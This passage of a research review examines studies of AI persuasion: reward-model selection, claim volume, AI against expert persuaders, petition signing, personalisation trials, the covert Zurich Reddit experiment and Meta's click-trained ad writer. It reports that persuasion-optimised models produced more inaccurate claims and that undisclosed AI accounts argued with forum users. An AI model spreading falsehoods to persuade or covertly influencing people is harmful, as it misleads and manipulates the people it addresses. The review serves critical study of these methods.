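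The conversation's advantage over the static message, initially about a third of its effect, had nearly disappeared in the one-month follow-up to the first experiment. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8pp to 3.2pp, and the effect of the static message from 6.1pp to 3.0pp. The margins of error are about 1 point and 1.5 points, so a modest lasting difference is possible. The follow-up covered GPT-4o without the reward model, so it doesn't show how long the gains from reply selection last.

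Two of the eight prompts in the study told the model to find out about the reader before arguing. Under "deep canvassing", it asked about the reader's views and listened. Under "moral reframing", it looked for the reader's values and fitted the argument to them. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, by 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points respectively. This is evidence about a trade-off more than about the value of knowing a reader, since asking questions leaves fewer turns for arguing. In the third experiment, conversations under these two prompts contained just over two factual claims on average, compared with nearly 22 under the prompt to use facts and evidence.

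### The number of claims

The evidence prompt was the most persuasive of the eight, at 10.6pp. Across prompts, the number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated with its persuasive effect at $r = 0.77$, although with so few prompts the confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30pp more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

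The number of claims is a good explanation of why some prompts beat others, but it explains less of the reward model's effect. With the reward model, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30pp each, these account for about 0.35pp, or 15%, of the 2.32pp gain. The other 85% must come from something else, such as stronger claims, better wording or a closer fit to the reader. The effect of adding claims therefore doesn't show that selecting replies for belief change rewards only arguments that work on everyone.

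When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. The researchers used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. For the March version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the evidence prompt and 78% under the others. In the open models, the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

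The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence wherever that would help, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test of lying, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The result is unwelcome for developers either way, because a reward for belief change does not penalize the errors that come with it.

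### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Nobody trained these models for persuasion, but the trials on opinions used the evidence prompt that had done best in 2025, so the prompt had been selected for persuasiveness. Four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were writing to a human or an AI.

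| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | How much further AI moved opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7pp | 8.2pp |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2pp | 5.6pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3pp | 4.6pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9pp | 5.9pp |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

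The most useful condition for identifying the mechanism is one in which the researchers slowed the AI down. It normally replied within a second, with an average of 294 words. When they restricted it to roughly the debaters' pace, about 55 words after a minute and a half, its advantage over debaters the team had coached against it disappeared. The conversations had as many turns as before, so the slowed AI had about as many messages from which to work out who the reader was. But the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well ($R^2 = 0.89$).

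So the AI's lead over experts seems to depend on how much it writes rather than on better insight into the reader. If insight had been its main advantage, the slowed AI should have kept some of its lead by choosing the right 55 words, although short replies leave less room for both tailored and general arguments.

Why volume works is less clear. Hackenburg and colleagues raise one possible explanation: a longer list of claims is more likely to include the argument that a particular reader is receptive to. Suppose each of 100 readers would be convinced by exactly one of ten arguments, with ten readers for each argument. A model that can give each reader only one argument convinces ten readers on average if it has no information about them, and all 100 if it has information about which argument suits each reader. A model that gives every reader all ten arguments convinces all 100 with or without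 that information.

In that case, a profile would gain 90 readers for a model that writes short replies and none for a model that writes long ones, even though the readers differ just as much in both cases. The gain from profiles in 2025 may therefore have been small because models that write long replies don't need information about their readers, not because readers are alike. If so, profiles should help most when replies have to be short.

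The results for different kinds of reader are consistent with an argument that has broad appeal. The AI's lead was significant on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, which were defined by traits such as age, politics and personality. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. However, subgroup averages don't show whether the AI used the same arguments on everyone, because it could have persuaded young and old equally well with different ones.

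The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether the reader felt that their partner had lied ($r = 0.05$), and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with readers feeling that they had learned something. Readers' ratings would therefore give little sign that a model trained on them was misinforming people.

In the fourth experiment, people talked with an AI or a canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. People who had talked to the AI also rated it higher on all seven persuasion techniques they were asked about. The researchers note that such uniformly high ratings may reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Asking readers how a model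 persuaded them is therefore a poor way to find out.

Most of the effect on political opinions had faded when the team surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9pp to 1.9pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3pp to 0.4pp, too little to detect. When participants in the fundraising experiment were offered another £1 four and a half months after their conversation, they gave no measurably larger share of it than the control group did. Measuring opinions only once, right after a conversation, can show that a response changed someone's mind, but it greatly overstates how much of that change will remain the following year.

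### Agreeing and acting

Companies usually care more about what people do than about their opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate page and agreed to receive messages from the campaign. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

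The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because with eight strategies a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. The strategies' effects on signatures also varied little, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points.

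A more direct comparison supports the same conclusion. The prompt that told the model to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at collecting signatures. The prompt that worked best for collecting signatures let the model mix all the strategies, including helping people plan when to act and asking for small commitments first.

Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. If a conversation leads a supporter to sign when they otherwise would not have, that is persuasion as defined here, even if their opinion stays the same.

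Measuring only opinions or only signatures can make it hard to tell persuasion from reader inference. Suppose a model trained to get signatures has learned to recognise supporters and urge them to sign. A researcher who measured only opinions would find them unchanged and might conclude that the model merely guesses what people think. A researcher who only counted signatures among the model's readers could not tell whether those people would have signed anyway. Researchers need both measurements and a control group to see that the model infers who the supporters are and then changes what they do.

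A test should therefore measure whatever the developer rewards. If a product learns from purchases, finding that it doesn't change opinions is weak evidence of whether it makes people buy. Opinions are still worth measuring alongside the action, because they show whether the model creates new supporters or mobilises existing ones.

### People who are paid to listen

All of these participants were paid survey takers, and ordinary readers differ from them in ways that could change the results. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not represent the UK population, but report that weighting it by age, sex and education made no real difference. They add that in earlier research, effects among online survey workers correlated strongly with effects in representative samples. They expect the ranking of methods to carry over to other people, though the effect sizes might not.

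Participants' attention is a harder problem than their demographics. In 2025, participants could have left after two turns with their full fee but stayed for seven on average, so payment alone did not keep them there. But they had already set time aside for a survey. The researchers doubt that many people would choose to hold long, fact-filled political conversations with an AI, and they cite early evidence that the conditions that make AI most persuasive are the hardest to reproduce outside a survey. The report on the expert trials adds that people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently from those who do.

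Paid participants may also report the change of opinion that they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that an effect still visible months later is hard to explain as politeness. That holds for the 1.9pp that remained, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11pp was a real change of mind that wore off. Comparisons between persuaders are safer, since people who talked to a human had much the same reason to be polite. The petition results are also safer, because people are less likely to give a campaign their name and email address just to please a researcher.

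The objection is usually about the size of the effects, but it could also apply to the balance between the two mechanisms. In a survey, the topic is assigned and participants have agreed to discuss it. Ordinary readers bring their own questions, often in words that reveal their views, and can leave when a reply annoys or bores them. Their messages therefore give a model more information about them, and using that information matters more when the model has to keep them reading. The finding that the number of claims matters more than knowledge of the reader comes from people who had agreed to read what the AI wrote, so it may not hold for readers who stop before reaching most of the claims.

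## Trials that vary what the model knows about the reader

Researchers can measure how much knowledge of the reader helps a model persuade by giving the model that knowledge in some conversations and withholding it in others. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in a large study and found a gain of 0.43 percentage points. Several smaller trials report gains that look many times larger, often because of what they compared the tailored response with. Measuring the effect of tailoring requires a comparison with an untailored response from the same model. Some trials instead use a human opponent, a response written for somebody else, or a message that allows no reply, and each of these comparisons mixes the effect of tailoring with other effects.

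### Debating GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates on 30 US political and social questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another person. They also randomized whether the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

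In the best-known result, participants who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of reaching a higher level of agreement with their opponent than participants who debated a human without that data. This figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of the data.

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, compared with a human who had no data | Distinguishable from zero? |
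|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | Yes |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | No |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | No |

Dividing GPT-4's result with the data by its result without the data gives $1.812/1.219 = 1.487$, or 48.7% higher odds. The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later found a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, they changed the p-value to 0.07 and gave a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now advise caution in crediting the advantage to personalisation rather than to GPT-4's general persuasiveness.

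Suppose 30% of participants would side with GPT-4 after a debate in which it had no data about them. Raising the odds by 48.7% would bring that share to 39%, with an interval from 29% to 49%. The trial is therefore compatible with both no benefit and a very large one.

The setting should have suited tailoring, because the prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, too few to cover every argument. But when GPT-4 received the data, it also received an instruction to use them "astutely" to craft more convincing arguments, so part of any gain could come from being told to try harder.

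Hardly any other trial compares personalised models with humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders. Only one estimate, the one from these debates, came from a model with personal data.

### A generic message that does as well

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used a design better suited to isolating the effect of tailoring. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view on either immigration or the place of teachers' own social and political views in the classroom. Some participants read a single generic message, and others read a single message that GPT-4 tailored to their survey answers. Two other groups had six-turn conversations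 in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that encourages people to find their own reasons to change. Control groups received no persuasion on the issue.

The messages and conversations generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither messages written for the individual nor conversations were clearly more persuasive than the generic message, and motivational interviewing often did worst.

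The experiments could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.5 to 2 points between conditions, which is large relative to the total effect. They would probably have missed a tailoring gain of one point, even though it would have made the messages 25% to 40% more effective. They would certainly have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

It is also unclear how much the tailoring changed. The researchers had another model summarise the core argument of each text in a sentence, and the summaries of the generic and tailored messages largely overlapped. GPT-4 seems to have used the survey answers to adjust the presentation while making much the same case to everyone. The overlap lets the researchers rule out a difference in argument quality, but it also makes the experiment a weak test of *choosing* a different argument for each reader, which is where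 knowing about the reader might help most.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defend a similar null result for political messages that a model had tailored to people's demographic traits. They note that they tried one model and one way of prompting it, and that their finding might be a lower bound on what language models can do with such data.

### Why personality-matched adverts look more effective

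Results are more favourable when models write adverts and appeals for people with particular personalities. In a set of seven experiments published in 2024, only the last included a generic message. The others tested whether, for example, extraverts preferred an iPhone advert written for extraverts to one written for introverts, or responded to it more than other people did. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) nevertheless describes the set as showing that personalised messages consistently outperformed generic ones.

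In the experiment with a generic message, 297 people who had already taken a personality test saw adverts for a weekend in Rome and for a pair of trainers. ChatGPT wrote the tailored versions around each person's most distinctive trait. People whose first Rome advert was tailored said they would pay $117 more for the trip, on a scale up to $2,000, than people whose first was generic. There was no clear difference for the trainers. The generic adverts came from a one-line request to write a short ad, so they were fairly easy to improve on. Argyle and colleagues asked for strong generic arguments, which are harder to improve on.

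The choice of outcome also matters, because people can rate an argument highly without changing their view. In most of the personality experiments, people judged how persuasive a message was or said what they would pay, whereas Argyle and colleagues asked for people's views on the political issue before and after the persuasion attempt. In one of the seven experiments, participants rated matched messages as more effective, but the matching had no detectable effect on what they were willing to spend or donate.

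Xu and colleagues found another reason for the mixed results, which is that tailored messages can differ in substance as well as style. They had GPT-4 write messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for readers high or low in two traits, openness to experience and conscientiousness. With 189 participants, they found a matching effect for only one of the four combinations of topic and trait. The smartwatch text for less open readers listed functions such as health monitoring and mobile payment, while the text for open readers presented the watch as "a timepiece of art". Participants as a whole preferred the practical version, presumably because people buy smartwatches for what they do.

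Personality matching worked more reliably when the researchers told the model which product features every version had to mention. They also found that some framings suit a topic regardless of the reader. An outgoing tone works for a music festival and a warm one for a charity, even with readers who are neither outgoing nor warm. If a model happens to choose such a framing for one group, the tailored message will beat a generic one because it works better for everyone. A company might then credit reader inference for an improvement that came from a better advert.

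Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the type of information the model received. A trait such as age or extraversion helps a persuader only if people who differ in it respond to different arguments. A person's own reasons for holding a view are probably a better guide. Argyle and colleagues used demographic and political characteristics, and they leave open the possibility that information that is harder to obtain would have had a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues supplied participants' own explanations of their views and found little gain, but the model could have learned much the same from the conversations themselves.

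### Appeals written for the wrong person

To check whether a message works because it fits the reader, researchers can also show it to someone it does not fit. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) did this with donation appeals in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short posts for six real cancer charities and could split a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one addressed to the participant's own combination of age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and one addressed to roughly the opposite combination. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

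In both experiments, correctly tailored posts received more money than wrongly tailored ones. It is tempting to take that gap as the value of knowing the reader. But if $M$, $G$ and $W$ are the average results for matched, generic and wrongly tailored appeals, then

$$M - W = (M - G) + (G - W),$$

and only $M - G$ is a gain over saying the same thing to everyone. The other part, $G - W$, is the harm of addressing people as someone they are not.

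In the first experiment, matched posts had no significant advantage over generic ones, and the gap between matched and mismatched posts arose because mismatched posts did worse than generic ones. In the second, matched posts beat generic ones, while mismatched and generic posts raised almost the same amount. Comparing only matched and mismatched posts would have shown a gap in both experiments, but not that it had a different source in each.

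The second experiment even gives both answers at once, depending on the measure:

| Measure in the second experiment | Matched | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus donated per post, all posts | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Rated persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts, 1 to 7 | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |

Nearly all of the gap in donations comes from the match raising them, while all of the gap in ratings of the AI's posts comes from the mismatch lowering them.

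Even the donation figures don't prove that fit produced the whole 2.6-point gain, because writing for a definite audience might make an appeal more vivid for any reader. If that added 1.25 points for every reader, and a good or bad fit then added or subtracted 1.35, matched posts would raise $11.1 + 1.25 + 1.35 = 13.7\%$ and wrong ones $11.1 + 1.25 - 1.35 = 11.0\%$, as observed. A generic control group can't separate these two explanations.

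It is also unclear how much the AI posts contributed to the donation result. The second experiment reused the GPT-4.5 posts from the first, where tailoring brought no gain. The human-written posts were new, and people wrote the tailored ones for others like themselves. The effect of tailoring on donations did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, but the new human posts may have contributed to the change between experiments. Because the bonus was fixed, a post could raise more just by drawing money away from the other five, so the experiments measure how appeals compete, not whether tailoring makes people more generous.

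The figures do show what a model risks by guessing. If it guesses the reader correctly with probability $a$, its average result is $aM + (1-a)W$, which beats a generic appeal when

$$a > \frac{G-W}{M-W}.$$

For the donations in the second experiment, the accuracy threshold is $0.1/2.7$, or about 4%, so tailoring would raise donations even if the model's guesses were rarely right. For the ratings of the AI's posts, no accuracy is high enough, because even a perfect match scored no better than a generic post. Training a model on those ratings would discourage tailoring, or at least tailoring to wrong guesses. A model's real mistakes would probably do less damage than the mismatches in these trials, since a model that misjudges somebody's age may still be right about their politics.

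### A conversation compared with a message

In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations* (White, Allen and colleagues, 2025), 1,952 people divided a dollar between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which evaluators rate among the most effective charities. Compared with a control conversation, a static persuasive message from a language model raised donations to the foundation by 28.7%, and a personalised conversation raised them by 46.6%. Donations were about 14% higher after the personalised conversation than after the message ($1.466/1.287 = 1.14$).

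White and colleagues present this as evidence of the potential of personalisation, but the two conditions also differed in other ways. In a conversation, people can ask questions and raise objections, they usually spend longer on the subject, and they may feel some social pressure. Any of these could raise donations even if the model used the same arguments with everyone. White and colleagues could have measured how much of the difference came from tailoring by adding a third group, who talked with a model that kept to a fixed list of arguments whatever they told it about themselves.

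Other trials leave it unclear how much effect interaction has on its own. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations moved political opinions considerably more than static messages did, while Argyle and colleagues found no clear difference. Tailoring might account for most of the 14% or none of it, depending on which result applies to donations.

### Heart rate and pupils

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, studied a chatbot that received information participants did not know they were giving, unlike what people reveal in a survey or typed message. The 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the four, the chatbot received the participant's heart rate and pupil size at each turn. The researchers told participants this only after the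 second conversation.

While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, their opinions shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale with sensing than without, or 9.5% of the scale's range. Participants moved at least one point towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

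Reader inference may not explain this very large gain, because when the researchers switched the sensing on, they also told the model to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the signals and the instruction to use them, in 15.1% with the instruction alone and in 2.8% with the signals alone. The two together visibly changed the replies, but the test doesn't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly.

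In the conversation logs, about 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark when sensing was on, compared with 92% when it was off. A simpler possibility is that a chatbot that asserts more and asks less persuades people better, regardless of their pulse. Wei and colleagues leave open whether this change in style explains the ratings. A good test would have been to give the chatbot another participant's readings and leave the instructions unchanged. If the advantage survived, the participant's own readings could not have been responsible for it.

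After the researchers told people about the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but its association with opinion change did not clearly weaken. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings. If the pattern held in a larger trial, it would mean that telling people about tailoring lowers their opinion of the persuader without making them harder to persuade.

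### Unannounced persuasion on Reddit

All of these participants knew they were in a study. The posters in the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment did not. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers used AI-powered accounts to reply to people on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes a poster's mind, the poster can award it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract about the experiment, reports on three kinds of AI reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random:

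- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** they also saw a profile of the poster, with gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another language model had inferred these traits from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on past comments that had earned deltas, wrote the reply.

For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8% and community-aligned replies 9.0%. Ordinary users' comments earned one 2.7% of the time.

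The profile's apparent benefit is thus 1.2 percentage points. The analysis covers 478 posts, and if the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 8 points either way. The models writing the generic replies also already had the information most likely to help them, because people on this forum explain at length what they believe and why. The profile added guesses about traits such as age or location, and the experiment does not show how accurate those guesses were.

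The result for the fine-tuned model is more surprising, because its training came closest to optimising for the outcome. It was trained on comments that had changed somebody's mind, but did about half as well as models without that training. Those comments were also written in the style of ordinary forum users. Because examples of successful persuasion don't show why they succeeded, the model may have picked up the style along with whatever made the comments work. Hackenburg and colleagues also gained almost nothing from fine-tuning on conversations that had moved opinions.

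A delta is better evidence of persuasion than a thumbs-up because the poster states a view first and awards the delta for a change in it. But deltas are public and the forum encourages them, and posters may award one for a minor qualification. The team also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts it commented on from the analysis because they were later deleted. If the type of reply affected which posts were deleted, the comparison would no longer be fully random.

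The experiment was controversial because its realism depended on not asking for consent. The researchers planned to inform the community only after the experiment ended, so the posters could not refuse either the profiling or the AI-written arguments. In the study's defence, the university's ethics committee had approved it, and a researcher checked every comment for harm before it was posted. The researchers also argue in the abstract that experiments with paid volunteers, who know they are being watched, may not reflect how people change their minds elsewhere. But checking comments for harm does not replace permission, and people who invite strangers to challenge an opinion have not agreed to let a machine infer their ethnicity and politics from their other posts. Users never voiced a suspicion of AI, which shows how well the concealment worked but not that they would have agreed to take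 part.

### Five days of relationship advice

A single reply gives a model little chance to benefit from learning about a person. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind followed 992 people who talked with a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. In one group, the chatbot received a summary of a long survey about the participant. In another, it received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and in the third, it had no information from outside the current session.

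Participants clearly noticed the tailoring, since they rated both informed chatbots' responses as much more personal. The tailoring did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or find it more competent. All three groups came to see the chatbot as closer, more competent and more useful over the five days, at much the same rate. Without the third group, the researchers could easily have attributed these gains to tailoring.

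After the first session, participants were less inclined to follow advice from the personalised chatbots than from the ordinary one, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. It had the same personalisation instructions as the chatbot with survey data, and these may have changed its manner. As in the heart-rate experiment, telling a model to adapt seems to have an effect of its own, here an unhelpful one. The difference in willingness to follow advice narrowed over the following days, mainly for the chatbot with survey data.

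Disclosure of personal details increased faster among people whose chatbot remembered them than in the control group, although these people did not report more intimate conversations. A chatbot that uses personal details may therefore collect more of them, which would make later reader inference easier even if the tailoring persuades nobody at first.

The trial has two limits as evidence about targeted persuasion. The chatbots used only what participants had stated, so the trial did not test the inferences that might be most useful to a model trained on outcomes. The chatbots also gave advice rather than arguing for an assigned position. The results show that remembering people for five days does not necessarily increase a chatbot's influence over them, but a chatbot trying to change their minds might use the same memories differently.

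### How large targeted persuasion could be

Only some of these trials compare a tailored response with a generic one from a similar source. Their results are as follows.

| Trial | Gain from correct tailoring | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | 48.7% higher odds of greater agreement | From −2.9% to +127.6% |
| Argyle and colleagues, political messages | No clear gain | Could have missed a gain below about 1.5pp |
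| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | No significant gain in donations | Human and AI posts combined |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | 2.6 points more of the bonus per post | Significant, human and AI posts combined |
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | 1.2pp more deltas | Roughly −7pp to +10pp |

The two trials that best measure effects on political opinions, by Argyle and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues, agree fairly well. Telling a capable model about its reader adds perhaps half a percentage point, and probably less than two, to the effect of a good generic argument. The results from the debates and the Reddit replies are too imprecise to contradict this, although the debates are usually cited as evidence of a large effect. Tailoring may do more for adverts and short appeals, which have no room to cover every reader's concerns, but the evidence for this comes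 from small donations and from what people said they would pay.

These estimates show what models do with a profile when a prompt tells them to use it. None of the models in the table had learned from readers' reactions which facts about a person call for which argument. A model trained on outcomes could discover connections that no prompt writer would think of, as Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot did when it learned to target people who liked red. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model had the chance to learn such connections from real conversations, but it gained little from a profile. That result comes from one reward model for British political issues, so it doesn't rule out larger gains elsewhere.

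If the effect of targeted persuasion is usually this small, knowing its size can help explain what happens when a company hides its readers' profiles from a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot's approval rate then falls by ten points. Half a point of extra persuasion could hardly account for that drop. More likely, the chatbot had been using the profiles to give people relevant answers or to agree with them. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because the chatbot might still be inferring the same traits from what people type.

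## What data from deployed systems can and cannot show

Unlike paid participants, people using deployed systems can scroll past a text or leave, and the samples are often far larger. But companies usually record what readers did, not what they thought beforehand, and a platform's software may also choose who sees a text. A higher score can therefore mean that the text changed its readers, that it suited them better, or that different people read it.

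### An ad writer trained on clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations on their ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model for this tool on clicks. Advertisers had often tried several texts for one ad while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. The team turned these records into about seven million pairs of texts, and labeled the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks per view) in each pair as preferred. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the pairs, which picked the preferred text in new pairs about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then used the reward model to train a small Llama model, penalizing length because the model tended to write ever longer ads.

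For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 US advertisers randomly received either the click-trained model or one trained only to imitate curated ads. Advertisers with the click-trained model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the standard error, runs from just under 1% to about 13%.

The model works from the advertiser's text and has no information about the individual reader, but Meta's delivery system has extensive data about readers and decides who sees which variation. The extra clicks may therefore not all be due to persuasion. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the click-through rate reflects the delivery system as well as the users.

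Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations, though no more ads, so the delivery system had more texts to choose from. Suppose half of an audience clicks on a text about price 4% of the time and on a text about quality 2% of the time, and the other half does the reverse. An ad with only one of these texts gets a 3% click-through rate. If the delivery system shows each half the text it clicks on more, an ad with both can get 4% without either text becoming more persuasive.

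The training data may have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference within each pair to the text, since the rest of the ad was the same. But the tool that produced the records also searched for the best-performing variation while the ads ran, so the two texts may have reached different people. The reward model could then have learned which texts get shown to people who click a lot.

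Clicks are also weak evidence that an ad changed anyone's mind. A person who already wants running shoes may click because the new text makes it clearer that the shop sells them. Every group in the experiment saw an ad, and the experiment measured clicks because purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal. It therefore shows that training on clicks produced more clicks, but not how much of the gain came from persuasion, clearer text or better matching.

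### Different ads, different audiences

When Meta has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The outcome depends on each advertiser's bid and the estimated chance that the user will respond. In an A/B test, the platform first splits the audience at random, so each person can see only version A or only version B. The auction then determines who within each group sees the ad. The people who see A can therefore differ from the people who see B. Researchers call this *divergent delivery*.

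*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) shows how this can reverse a result. In its example, ad A uses words, ad B uses numbers, and the audience consists of "poets" and "quants". The table gives each ad's effect, which we can read as extra sign-ups per 1,000 people who see it.

| Audience | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Same mix for both ads (57% quants) | 23 | 20 |
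| Different mixes (42% quants for A, 74% for B) | 20 | 24 |

Ad A works better on both groups, so it wins whenever the two ads have the same mix of readers. But the platform shows B mostly to quants, who respond well to either ad. The averages become

$$0.58 \times 12 + 0.42 \times 31 \approx 20 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.26 \times 8 + 0.74 \times 29 \approx 24,$$

and B appears to win. An advertiser would pick the weaker ad, and a model trained on the result would learn to write more like it. Adding a control group for each ad doesn't help, because the numbers in the table are already effects relative to seeing no ad. Each effect is correct for the people that ad reached, but they are different people.

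In 2018, Braun and Schwartz tested recruitment ads for the City of Detroit. They had not targeted either sex, but women made up 52.2% of those who saw the ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers. An experimenter could correct for sex, which Facebook reports, but Facebook also chooses who sees an ad by many characteristics that it does not report.

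In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured these hidden differences with data from Meta, where most of the team work. They compared audiences on 86 characteristics, 72 of which are numbers that Meta uses to summarise a user when it ranks ads. Across 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the differences between audiences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In 3,204 tests that compared people who could see an ad with a random control group who could not, only 0.16% of the differences did.

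The 22% includes tests in which advertisers deliberately chose different audiences or budgets. When both versions had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding rules, the figure was 14.4% for ads aimed at conversions, such as purchases, and 5.1% for ads aimed at being widely seen. So the audiences differ more when the platform tries to show ads to people who will act, and such actions are the kind of outcome a developer would most want to train on.

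Burtch and colleagues regard divergent delivery as intentional and useful, because advertisers want to know how an ad will perform once the delivery system is choosing its audience. That is reasonable for deciding which ad to run, but divergent delivery is a problem for testing whether a text persuades, because it mixes the text's effect with the platform's reader inference.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by setting the platform to reach as many people as possible, fixing where the ads appear and limiting repeat views. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance in three tests that came close to these conditions, but such tests are rare. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) adds the precaution of buying enough advertising to reach nearly everyone in the chosen audience, which leaves little room for the delivery system to affect who sees the ads.

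### The dispute over psychologically targeted ads

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised this objection in 2018 against field studies that used Facebook campaigns to test ads tailored to people's psychological traits. They argued that Facebook's algorithms could have affected the results by choosing who saw each ad. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers who ran the campaigns agreed that such algorithms could threaten the validity of field studies in general, but thought they were unlikely to explain the campaigns' results.

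In the later measurements, audiences often differed even when advertisers set up both ads identically, which supports the general objection. The measurements don't show how large the bias was in the disputed campaigns. Even without bias, more clicks on a matched ad would show only that the match affected what people clicked on. The ad might have changed what they wanted, or it might have described a product they already wanted in terms they recognised.

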